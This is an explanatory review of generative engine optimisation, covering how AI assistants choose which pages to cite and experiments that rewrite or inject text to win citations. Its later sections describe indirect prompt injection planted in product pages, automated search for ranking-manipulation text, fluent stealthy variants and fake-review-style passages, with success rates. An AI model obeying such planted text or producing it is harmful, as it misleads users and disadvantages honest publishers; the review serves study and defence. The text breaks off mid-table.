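# Can publishers manipulate which sources AI assistants cite, and how can an assistant's vulnerability be measured?

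## How an AI assistant comes to cite a page

An AI assistant can search the web and answer questions in prose, with links to some of the pages it found. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results all work this way. An assistant reads some of the search results and links to a few, whereas a search engine leaves the reader to choose from a page of them. Anyone who publishes on the web therefore has a reason to want one of the assistant's few links.

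Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it more often. It includes honest work, such as putting a clear answer near the top of a page, and deceptive work, such as inventing customer reviews. How much either can achieve depends on what happens between a user asking a question and the assistant citing a page.

### From the question to the link

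Suppose someone asks an assistant how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and a small seed company has a good article on the subject. The question, but not the company, is an example from *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, a guide Google (2026) published in May.

The assistant may not search at all. Its language model learned a good deal about lawns in training and could answer from memory. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined almost 14,000 answers that search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. According to the logs, 15.6% of the answers involved no visit to any website. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, so the figure is out of date, but in its main developer interface OpenAI still lets the model decide whether to search. The seed company has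 very little influence over this step. It can write about things that change, such as prices or this year's products, for which a search is more likely, but it has no way of knowing when an assistant has answered a question about weeds from memory.

If an assistant does search, it usually doesn't use the user's exact words. Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several searches. For a question about a weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". An article about reseeding bare patches could answer the user well but match neither search. ChatGPT does something similar in stages. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing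 the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", though the researcher never mentioned CHS-114. ChatGPT may also add the user's approximate location or facts from saved memories, so two people who type the same words can get different searches.

A publisher can guess at these queries and cover the likely terms, but it cannot read them. Google's Search Console, a free reporting tool for website owners, offers a partial view. It groups the searches that led people to an AI answer featuring the site, and shows how often answers in each group linked to it. It does not list the queries the model wrote.

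In the next step, retrieval, the search returns candidate pages. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its version of the tool returns a title, an address and a snippet of text for each result. If the results fall short, the model can reword its query and search again. Google's AI features use the ordinary Google index, while ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search providers. Publishers have the most influence at this step, starting with whether they make their pages accessible. Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and that the site be included in AI features in Search Console. OpenAI asks sites to allow its search crawler but says this doesn't guarantee placement. Publishers can also match their wording more closely to likely queries, or place text on other websites that searches often return.

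A publisher cannot see the list of candidate pages or its own position on it. Researchers can get the list through OpenAI's developer interface, which returns every address the model consulted. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) used the interface to replay 651 questions, and all 22,315 page links in ChatGPT's answers pointed to pages that its own search had returned. The consumer app may behave differently from the small model they ran, but the result suggests that a page must appear in the search results to be cited.

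The system then ranks the candidates and puts passages from some of them into the context, which is the text available to the model when it writes. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can ask for a low, medium or high amount of search text, but the setting doesn't fix an exact length or number of sources. Some models can also open a page and search it for a phrase. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection as a cutoff, in which the system scores the candidates and passes on the best *k*. A small gain in score that moves the seed company's article from place *k* + 1 to place *k* therefore gives it some influence where it had none, while the same gain elsewhere on the list may do very little. The company can make each passage a good answer on its own, but it can't see the scores, the rival pages or which passage the system used.

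Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. In OpenAI's interface, each citation carries an address, a title and the position in the answer where it belongs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) altered the internal signals of one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find which components make it attach a citation. Those components relied heavily on shallow cues, above all on whether the document and the question named the same thing. This suggests that a model can link a page its answer is not based on, but does not prove it, because the study did not trace how the model composed the answer. The experiment also covered only one small model with one document at a time, so it does not settle how ChatGPT behaves.

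### Cited, used, listed, mentioned

A page can therefore figure in an answer in several ways, and studies that don't distinguish them are hard to compare. The seed company's article is *cited* if the answer links to it and uses its content. It is *used* if the answer takes its advice on reseeding from the article but doesn't link to it. It is *listed* if its link appears but the answer doesn't use its content, as can happen in ChatGPT's Sources panel, which shows "other relevant links" next to the cited ones. The company is *mentioned* if the answer names its brand, with or without a source.

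It is easier to count the pages an assistant links to than to tell which pages it used. Strauss and colleagues tried to measure the difference as an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages a model visited minus the number it cited. Perplexity's models visited about ten pages per question and cited three or four, and Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. The gap is a rough measure of unlinked use because Strauss and colleagues counted every page in the search log as used, and some of those pages may have contributed nothing.

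### Three probabilities

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, condenses the chain into a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(page retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

The last factor includes both ranking and the choice of passages. The equation is exact as long as the assistant links only pages that its search returned. This assumption was doubtful in 2025, when Strauss and colleagues could not find 7% of the citations by OpenAI's models in the search logs, either because the logs were incomplete or because the models had produced addresses from memory. Chen and Koudas found no such case a year later, so the assumption now looks reasonable, at least for ChatGPT.

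Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Say a search runs for 40% of the people who ask about weeds, the search returns the seed company's article 10% of the time, and the model cites the article in 12% of the cases in which it comes back. Then

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.0048,

or 0.48%, about one answer in two hundred. If the company rewrites the article so well that the last factor doubles, the result is 0.96%. If instead it finds a way to raise retrieval from 0.1 to 0.8, the result is 3.84%.

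The comparison is a little unfair, because the second change is eightfold and the first only twofold. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, but the factors differ in how much they can be improved and how hard that is. An article so persuasive that the model cites it every time a search returns it would still reach only 4%, because nine in ten searches don't return it. No change to the article can raise the total above 40% while the other 60% of users get their answer without a search.

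The same arithmetic explains why test results can differ so much from results in practice. An experimenter who gives the article directly to the model sets the first two factors to 1. The rewrite then raises the citation rate from 12% to 24%, which is correct for that setting but twenty-five times what the company would see in practice. Excluding the answers for which no search ran causes a smaller distortion, making the starting rate 1.2% instead of 0.48%. A rewrite can also double the last factor but halve retrieval, which leaves the overall citation rate unchanged. Martinez asks for the two to be reported separately for this kind of reason.

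### Who wants the citation, and how GEO got its name

Wen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair and wants neutral advice. The company that runs the assistant wants to give a helpful answer, while a chair retailer wants sales and hires a GEO agency to get its product into the reply. Firms such as Profound and AirOps sell such services. The demand is understandable, since 39% of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries used AI for product discovery and related tasks, according to a 2025 Salesforce survey that Wen and colleagues cite. News sites and other publishers want the readers that a link can bring. Fraudsters and propagandists also want a place in answers that people are inclined to believe.

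Aggarwal, Kalyan and Murahari (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They worried that website owners had little control over when and how assistants displayed their work, and proposed the technique as a remedy. Their main result, a gain in visibility of up to 40%, applies to pages that the experimenters had already given to the model.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) aims to rank a page high in a list that a person reads, whereas generative engine optimisation (GEO) has to get a page into a list that a model reads and also tries to influence what the model then writes. According to Wen and colleagues, GEO agencies repeatedly query assistants to see which sources they cite, then publish on outside platforms such as Reddit as well as on the client's own site.

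Google plays down the difference, saying that its AI features use the same ranking systems as ordinary search. It tells website owners to ignore much GEO advice, including creating special files for AI systems, cutting text into small chunks, and rewriting pages for machines. Google is describing only its own products, and what it says may not apply to others. Chen and Koudas, for instance, found that almost none of the pages ChatGPT retrieved ranked in Google's top fifty for the same queries.

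### Honest and dishonest influence

Honest improvements and fraud both reach the model as text on a page. If the seed company measures a germination rate of 92% and publishes it, the model may pick up the figure because it is specific and answers the question. A rival that makes up a rate of 97% benefits from the same tendency. Wen and colleagues describe both firms as maximising their exposure, with only the honest one constrained by truth. An assistant therefore cannot simply stop responding to whatever optimisers do, since much of what they do also makes a page useful.

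The line has to run through the content and the conduct of the publisher. Martinez proposes four tests, and a page must pass all of them:

1. The meaning survives. After the rewrite, the facts and their qualifications are still true.
2. The evidence is authentic. Anyone can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
3. There are no hidden instructions. The page informs its reader and does not issue commands to the model, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.
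4. The commercial interest is open. The page discloses it, and does not invent faults in competitors.

These standards are sensible, but they are more useful for judging known cases than for finding undetected ones. Hidden commands may be visible in the page, but checking a germination rate takes outside work, and an undisclosed payment can't be detected from the text. The standards are also fairly permissive. A seed company that compares five lawn mixes, puts its own first, gives true figures and signs its name would seem to pass. Google's spam policy forbids making separate pages for every variation of a query when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers, so a publisher could meet Martinez's standards with a thousand truthful pages and still break Google's rules.

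### Retrieval and training

An assistant can fetch a web page when somebody asks a question, but the page can also affect the model much earlier, if the developer includes it in the training data. OpenAI runs separate crawlers, OAI-SearchBot for search and GPTBot for material that may go into training, and a website can allow one and block the other.

A retrieved page can change an answer soon after it enters the index, and the answer often links to it. Training material can affect answers only after a new model is trained on it, and the model then repeats what it learned without citing a source. For 46% of the brand names that ChatGPT brought up unprompted, Chen and Koudas found no supporting cited page that named the brand.

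What a model learned in training also helps determine which pages its searches return. When the model behind ChatGPT already associated a brand with a question, it included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, against 11% otherwise. Chen and Koudas suggest that a company could gain citations by changing what a model knows about it, but they did not test this hypothesis. The evidence on manipulated citations deals mainly with retrieval, and how far a long campaign could shape the next generation of models is largely a separate, open question.

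## Experiments that rewrite one page among a fixed set of sources

The simplest way to test whether a change to a page affects an assistant's answer is to skip the search and supply the pages directly. In a fixed-source experiment, a researcher gives a language model a question and a set of pages, records the answer, then changes one page and asks again. Because everything else stays the same, any difference beyond the normal variation between answers comes from the edit. Most research on generative engine optimization (GEO) uses this method, including the study that gave the field its name.

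### The original experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues compiled GEO-bench, a set of 10,000 queries from sources that included Bing and Google searches, Oxford essay questions and a Reddit forum. For each query they saved the text of Google's top five results. They then gave the five pages to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and told it to put a citation after every sentence of its answer. Their main results come from the 1,000 queries they set aside for testing.

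For each query, the researchers picked one of the five pages at random and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite it in nine ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, making the page more fluent, simpler or more authoritative. Others added quotations, statistics, references or more of the query's words.

To compare the answers, they needed a measure of how much of an answer belongs to each page. Their main one, position-adjusted word count, credits a page with the words in each sentence that cites it, and gives more credit to earlier sentences:

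score of a page = Σ [words in sentence × e^(−position of sentence ÷ number of sentences)] ÷ words in the whole answer

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the page. If a sentence cites several pages, each page gets an equal share of its words. The researchers then scale the scores so that the scores for all the pages add up to 100%.

Suppose an answer about weeds has three sentences, of 20, 10 and 30 words. The first cites a seed company's article, the second cites both the article and a university page, and the third cites only the university. The three positions have weights of 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368, so the scores are

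seed company: (20 × 0.717 + 5 × 0.513) ÷ 60 = 0.282

university: (5 × 0.513 + 30 × 0.368) ÷ 60 = 0.227

After scaling, the seed company has 55% of the answer and the university 45%. A plain word count would give the company 42%, so the weighting puts the company ahead. Aggarwal and colleagues justified the weighting with data on how often people click on higher and lower search results, not with observations of people reading AI answers.

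Unedited pages scored 19.3 on average, close to the 20 that each of five equal pages would get. Added quotations raised the score to 27.2, statistics to 25.2, better fluency to 24.7 and added references to 24.6. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO tactic of repeating search terms, lowered it to 17.7. That drop may be noise. In a second set of figures, averaged over five random seeds, pages with keyword stuffing and unedited pages both scored 19.8, while pages with added quotations scored 27.1.

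### The "40%"

The increase from 19.3 to 27.2 is the main origin of the often repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. This is a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting value, and was produced by the best of nine methods. As Martinez points out, it doesn't mean that 40% more readers will click, or that a search is 40% more likely to return the page. It also doesn't mean that the model cites the page more often, since answers that would have cited the page anyway can devote more words to it.

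The figures also change as people repeat them. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance* (2026), a study of British gambling brands, cites gains of 40% from adding references, 37% from statistics, 22% from quotations and 3% from keyword stuffing. In the original main results, references gained 27% and keyword stuffing lost 8%. The 37% and 22% figures match a separate, smaller test on Perplexity.

The smaller test on Perplexity can help answer the objection that GPT-3.5-turbo was not a real assistant, but it didn't involve a search either. The researchers couldn't choose Perplexity's web sources, so they uploaded the texts as files for 200 queries. Adding quotations to a page raised its word-count score from 24.1 to 29.1. Adding references raised that score to 26.8, but lowered the page's score from 24.7 to 19.0 on a second measure, in which a language model judged how prominent each source was.

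Another problem with treating the results as advice is that the rewriting model could make things up. In one example, it attributed a figure on Swiss chocolate to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. In another, it added a claim that the use of robots had increased by 70%, and visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez notes that the experiment did not strictly require such additions to be true. It therefore measured the effect of text that looks like evidence, which makes it less helpful to an honest publisher and more relevant to manipulation.

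### When all five pages change

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once to see what would happen if everyone followed the same advice. When they added references to every page, the page Google ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible and the top-ranked page became 30.3% less visible.

The reported changes arise partly because the five shares always add up to 100%, so the pages cannot all gain, and because a page that starts with a small share needs few extra words to double it. If the top page began with 40% of the answer and the fifth with 5%, these changes would take them to about 28% and 11%, and the top page would still be well ahead.

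The arithmetic doesn't explain why the lower-ranked pages gained at the expense of the top one. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a language model responds to the text itself, while Google also counts things that small publishers struggle to get, such as links from other sites. They therefore hoped GEO would help small publishers compete. They may be right, but all five pages in the test had already reached Google's top five, which most small publishers' pages never do.

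### Evidence that changes the answer

A page can supply much of an answer's text without affecting its conclusion. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, measured which answer a model gave when its sources disagreed. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They gave a model one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and tested each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

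Next, they edited the passages that argued for yes. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more neutral, either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially. Even adding an opening line that said which question the text was about, without any evidence, had this effect. Unedited passages that were more similar to the question also had higher win rates in four of the five models, all except GPT-4. Readability made no difference.

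Wan and colleagues tried simply asking models how convincing they found single passages, but the ratings had little to do with which passages won.

The result for references can be reconciled with that of Aggarwal and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. A model may quote a well-referenced page at length and still agree with a page that argues the opposite. Wan and colleagues also required a yes-or-no answer, whereas a real assistant would often describe both positions. They used models such as LLaMA-2 and Claude Instant, which are now several generations old, so their finding about references may not hold for current models. Tests of newer models have again found that relevance is important.

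### Does the advice hold up?

In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried the nine rewrites on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They kept the original test queries and measure but took the five competing pages for each query from a stored copy of the web.

| Rewrite | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
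|---|---:|---:|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| References | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.9 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Unusual words | 20.5 | 19.2 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 18.1 |

The gain from quotations fell from 41% to 19%, and the gain from statistics almost disappeared. The gain from fluency declined least. The change of pages may explain some of this, but a publisher who followed the original ranking of methods would have chosen badly for Gemini.

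The results were worse still when Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, asked a different question: does the answer cite the page any earlier? They used more than 1,900 queries in six domains, covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain brought a statistically significant improvement. (The 54 is their own count; their results table has ten methods and so 60 combinations.)

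All three successes were in shopping. Two came from adding a summary for language models at the top of an otherwise unchanged page, which moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average and video games up by 0.24. The third came from combining the other rewrites, which moved retail products up by 0.18 places. Adding statistics moved debate pages down by 0.80 places. No method worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the gains on GPT-4o-mini shrank as more publishers adopted the same method.

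Moving an unedited page to first place in the context had a much larger effect, ranging from 0.70 places in news to 2.77 in retail. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. The result shows how much a publisher could gain from ranking first, but it somewhat overstates the case for SEO because the researchers put the page there by hand, whereas a publisher has to outrank competitors.

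Puerto and colleagues attribute the original experiment's much larger gains to its use of word count, which can rise without the model citing the page any earlier. That is a fair point, but they also say that Aggarwal and colleagues' own position-adjusted scores show a general decrease, which seems to be mistaken. Adding quotations raised the plain word count from 19.5 to 27.8 and the adjusted one from 19.3 to 27.2, nearly the same gain. A better reading is that the rewrites did lead GPT-3.5-turbo to devote more words to the page, that they have a smaller effect on newer models, and that extra words rarely lead to an earlier citation.

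Rules of thumb for online shops did little better. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) matched each of 7,151 Reddit requests for product advice with ten Amazon listings, and had GPT-4o rank the listings before and after one was rewritten. Of the fifteen rewriting instructions tested, ten had a negligible or harmful effect. The best, which stressed a product's advantages over its rivals, gained 0.71 places, while an advertising style lost 0.43 and cutting the text to one sentence lost 1.66. Not all fifteen were serious proposals. One, included as a deliberate example of bad practice, told the model to write a short story and leave out the product details, and it lost 4.03 places.

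### One difference at a time

A rewrite changes many things at once. Adding statistics may also make a page longer or more relevant to the question, so the cause of even a clear gain is uncertain. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) addressed this by comparing pairs of pages that differed in a single respect. All three authors work at Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out a GEO checklist based on the results.

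The researchers started with 100 product reviews and had GPT-4o replace the names of brands and publishers with invented ones, so that a model couldn't favour companies that appeared in its training data. For each of 18 factors, GPT-4o then produced 80 pairs of texts that were meant to differ only in that factor, with lengths within 5% of each other. For example, one text might state a price and the other omit it. They checked 300 of the 1,440 pairs by hand and found no unintended differences.

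Each model received each pair of texts as if a web search had just returned it. The researchers phrased each question in three ways, put the two texts in both orders and ran every version five times, making 80 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 trials per factor. The test of order needed only half as many. There were 42,000 trials per model and 252,000 across all six models. The researchers recorded which text each answer cited first. Since 86.4% of the answers contained only one distinct link, the other text usually got no citation.

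The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model is equally likely to cite either text first, and a ratio of 6 means the odds are 6 to 1, or about 86%, that it cites the expected text first. Ratios above 10,000 mean only that one text was cited first almost every time.

| Comparison | Lowest ratio among six models | Highest ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the topic of the question / off topic | 221 | over 10,000 |
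| First in the context / second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 / dated 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
| States a price / doesn't | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Contains the query's terms / lacks them | 6.0 | 40 |
| Supports its claims with evidence / doesn't | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
| Organised in sections / dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call the first four factors gatekeepers and report ratios above 100 for them in every model, but in their own figures the ratio for price is below 100 in four of the six models, and the ratio for dates is below 100 in two. Some of the estimates also carried warnings that the statistical model had not fitted properly. The broad order is still believable, because relevance and position also stood out in the experiments of Wan, Puerto and their colleagues, which used other models and other kinds of question.

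Dates seem to matter most when the model can compare two of them. A text dated 2019 lost heavily to one dated 2026, but only narrowly to an undated one, with ratios between 1.3 and 2.3. In most models, a text dated 2026 had only a modest advantage over an undated one. This is a problem for anyone who runs an assistant, because a publisher can change the date on an old page without revising the text, and the model can't detect this from the text.

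Formatting made almost no difference in this experiment, which casts doubt on much of the advice about headings and bullet points. But the model received each text whole, and formatting could still matter in an assistant that splits pages into passages before the model reads them.

### Rewriters that learn from the model

All the methods so far are fixed recipes, which somebody thought up in advance. A learned rewriter works out its instructions from the answers of the model it is trying to influence. The system that Wu and colleagues built, AutoGEO, does this in several steps:

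1. For each of thousands of queries, it finds the two pages with the largest difference in visibility in the model's answer.
2. A language model explains what might account for the difference and reduces the explanation to short points.
3. It merges the points from all the queries into general rules and discards the vague or doubtful ones.
4. A language model rewrites new pages to follow the rules that remain.

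Many of the rules are unsurprising, such as covering the whole topic and explaining how and why things happen when the question is a research one. The rules for commercial questions put more emphasis on clear recommendations and step-by-step instructions. What works seems to depend more on the subject than on the model, because the rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%, while the rules for shopping and for general questions overlapped by only 35% to 40%.

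AutoGEO raised scores much more than the fixed recipes did. With Gemini, it raised the score on the original test queries from 19.4 to 34.9, while the best recipe reached 23.7. On a set of research questions, it raised the score from 20.2 to 43.8, while the best recipe reached 27.8. A rewritten page could take up more than two fifths of an answer based on five sources. On the original queries, the score rose less with other models, from 20.7 to 26.7 with GPT-4o-mini and from 19.3 to 22.3 with Claude 3 Haiku.

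Wu and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting, rewarding it for visibility, for following the rules and for keeping the original page's meaning. It cost less than 1% as much to run and still beat every fixed recipe on Gemini. The scores for Gemini and GPT mostly support their claim that the rewrites preserve answer quality, but for Claude on the research questions, a measure of the answers' faithfulness to their sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0.

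Bagga and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They showed GPT-4o an instruction for rewriting listings and the rank changes it had produced, asked for a better instruction, and repeated this ten times. All fifteen of the final instructions improved rank, by between 0.68 and 1.61 places. Even the short-story instruction went from a loss of 4.03 places to a gain of 1.22. The fifteen also became more alike, which suggests that the procedure found something general about how GPT-4o ranks products. In a later version of the study with five ranking models, 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and model improved, and the improvements carried over to GPT-5 and Claude, neither of which was used for feedback during the search.

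It is unclear whether these rewrites are honest improvements or manipulation. Fourteen of the fifteen starting instructions told the rewriter to keep to the facts, and twelve of the improved ones did. Bagga and colleagues see this as a sign that accuracy helps, although a ranking model that sees only the listing cannot check its accuracy. In the later version, they also told the ranking models to mark down manipulative listings, then searched for instructions that would avoid detection. As the search moved from listings full of superlatives to sober, factual-sounding prose, the flag rate fell from 100% to below 8%, and the effect on rank with GPT-5 went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

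The researchers conclude that the ranking models reward better content. Their result suggests that crude hype fails when a model is checking for it. But a false claim in a neutral tone would look the same to the model as a true one, and the test of the flag did not distinguish between the two.

Testing an assistant only with fixed rewriting recipes can understate its vulnerability. On Gemini, for the original queries, the largest gain from a fixed recipe was 22%, while a rewriter trained on Gemini's answers achieved 80%. Someone with a strong commercial motive can afford to train such a rewriter.

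### Before the model reads the page

Fixed-source experiments are good at establishing cause and effect because the researcher changes only one page. On the live web, the pages that assistants cite differ from the rest in subject, age, owner and search ranking, any of which could explain the citations. The experiments leave little doubt that editing a page in the model's context can change how much of the answer comes from that page and whether the model cites it first.

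This control makes the experiments artificial. The model chooses among two, five or ten preselected pages and usually receives their full text. A working assistant may put only a few passages into the context, and may leave out a quotation near the bottom of the page. Experiments with invented brand names also don't show how much a famous name would help. Newer work has mostly kept the same format. For example, *AgenticGEO* (2026), which describes another learned rewriter, pairs each query with five documents.

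The most serious omission is the effect of rewriting on retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't test how their rewrites affected a page's place in search results, though they thought any effect would be small. Bagga and colleagues make a similar assumption, reasoning that a search system should treat a rewritten listing much like the original if the rewrite preserves its meaning. But Martinez reports that rewriting for citations can make a page harder to retrieve, which could cancel the gain in citations.

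## Experiments with text written to steer the model

Most of the rewrites tested so far could also have improved a page for human readers. A publisher can instead add text solely to make the model favour the page. Researchers began testing such text in 2024, mostly on shopping questions, where a ranked list of products makes success easy to measure and sellers have an obvious motive.

### Commands, automated search and sales talk

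The most direct method is to put text in a page that tells the model what to recommend, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the user's question and the web pages together, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's request from a command planted in a page. An attacker only needs to publish a page that the model will read.

Automated search is more laborious. A program tries many sequences of words and keeps those that move a product up the model's list. If the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the program can calculate which changes are most promising. It looks for added text that minimises

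loss = −log Pr(answer begins with the target product | question, product descriptions, added text)

The resulting text is often gibberish because the formula doesn't reward readable prose. The weights of open models such as Llama are public, but those of ChatGPT and Gemini are secret. An attacker without the weights can repeatedly submit drafts to the model, record how it ranks them, and have another language model revise the best ones.

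A seller can also use ordinary prose to make extravagant claims about its product or disparage a rival's. This again requires only the ability to publish, and it is hard to distinguish from advertising. The methods overlap because an automated search can produce commands or sales copy as well as gibberish.

### The first experiments

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave Llama-2 descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. They used the model's weights to find text that would promote a $199 machine, which the model almost never recommended. The machine reached first place after 100 rounds of search when the products stayed in the same order. When the researchers shuffled the products, the text improved the machine's rank in about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in most of the others.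 For an $89 machine that usually came second, the text lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Searching on shuffled lists produced text that worked better for both machines. The earlier text had apparently adapted to one arrangement of the prompt, which is a serious weakness on the web because a seller can't know what will surround its page.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, queried the models repeatedly instead of using their weights. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and tried to promote the brand that the model ranked lowest. One language model wrote text to insert in that brand's page, another ranked the products, and the first then revised its most successful attempts. The target rose by an average of 3.4 places with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and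 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. Page content normally had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked products largely by brand, but the inserted text still changed its rankings.

The researchers then tried Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages. They added the text they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo to copies of the manufacturers' pages, which they hosted on their own server. The promoted products rose by 2.89 places on average, a little over half the distance to the top. The text could therefore work on a different model, even after a commercial system had processed the page. The experiment did not test whether Perplexity would find the pages itself, because the researchers gave it the addresses.

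Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between real cameras and fictitious ones advertised on the researchers' website. Adding a command to the model on a fictitious camera's page raised that camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. An answer could recommend more than one camera, and the rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%. The questions named the website because the test pages were too obscure to appear in a general search.

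A smaller test avoided this problem by using two pages that already ranked in the top five for the research group's name. The researchers added a footnote to one page saying that it was the only reliable source about the group. Bing Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity all gave that page undue weight, and Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the group's main website. This test is closer to a real search, although few publishers compete to rank for a research group's name.

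Steering text on one page can promote another. Nestaas and colleagues planted a command on one page to make Bing cite only a fictitious newspaper on a different page. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the command, so anyone who checked only the cited pages would have missed the cause.

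Commands were the most effective technique in the search tests, but they weren't always necessary. In a related experiment, the models chose between software tools based on their descriptions. Merely favourable descriptions had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about a tool or its competitors worked without any command. A model that learned to ignore every planted command could therefore still be influenced by exaggerated claims.

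Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the Bing figures are history.

### Several sellers at once

If steering text helps one seller, its competitors have a reason to use it too. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied the number of pages that carried an attack. They report that a seller who had not yet attacked stood to gain by attacking, no matter how many rivals already had. Yet when attacks became common, the sellers as a group received fewer recommendations than if nobody had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves them all worse off.

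Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks, so the attacks did not cancel out and leave the original ranking intact. Refusing may be a sensible response to compromised sources, but it also means that honest sellers lose recommendations because of what their competitors publish.

### Making the text look natural

Even a simple filter can spot gibberish in a product description, so Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, searched for text that would raise a product's rank while reading fluently and avoiding obvious promotional words. They used the weights of four small open models and reported average ranks between 1.46 and 2.50 in lists of eight or ten products.

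*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a competing method called RAF, short for Rank Anything First. It adds one word or part of a word at a time, and gives readability more weight where the model is confident about what should come next. In shuffled lists of ten, RAF's targets had average ranks between 2.36 and 5.33, compared with about 5.5 expected by chance. StealthRank's targets averaged between 4.34 and 7.34 in the same tests, far worse than in the original study. Xing and colleagues say the earlier tests were biased because the target was always listed last. But Tang and colleagues describe putting it in a random position, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

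The highest success rate on commercial models comes from CORE, a method Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) presented in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. For each of 3,000 products, they collected ten results from Amazon's search and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok-3. The same model also wrote an argument for the target product, or a passage resembling a customer's review, and revised it after seeing the resulting ranking. With the most effective kind of text, the target reached first place in 80.3% of cases and the top five in 91.4%.

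In the main experiment, however, the target was always last in a fixed list of ten. Without added text, its success rate was 0% because the models largely kept Amazon's order. This makes the improvement look as large as possible. The last position may also have helped the text work, since the command that Nestaas and colleagues planted for the newspaper was most effective on the last page Bing read. The experiment shows that steering text can overcome a very poor starting position, but the 80.3% can't be applied to a product that starts fourth or to a list whose order changes.

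CORE also makes it harder to separate persuasion from fraud. An account of buying and using a product is a fake review if nobody bought the product, and it would fail Martinez's test of authentic evidence however natural it sounded.

### One test for fifteen methods

These studies are hard to compare because each used its own products, prompt and scoring. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, put 15 methods through the same test, with 729 targets and ten random orders of each list. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named query set of Aggarwal and colleagues.) They measured

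gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A gain of 1 means moving from last place to first, so a gain of 0.179 in a list of ten is a rise of about 1.6 places.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Moved to first place, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated-query search, adapted from Pfrommer and colleagues | Repeated queries | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |
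| Rewrite combining several styles | Ability to publish | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
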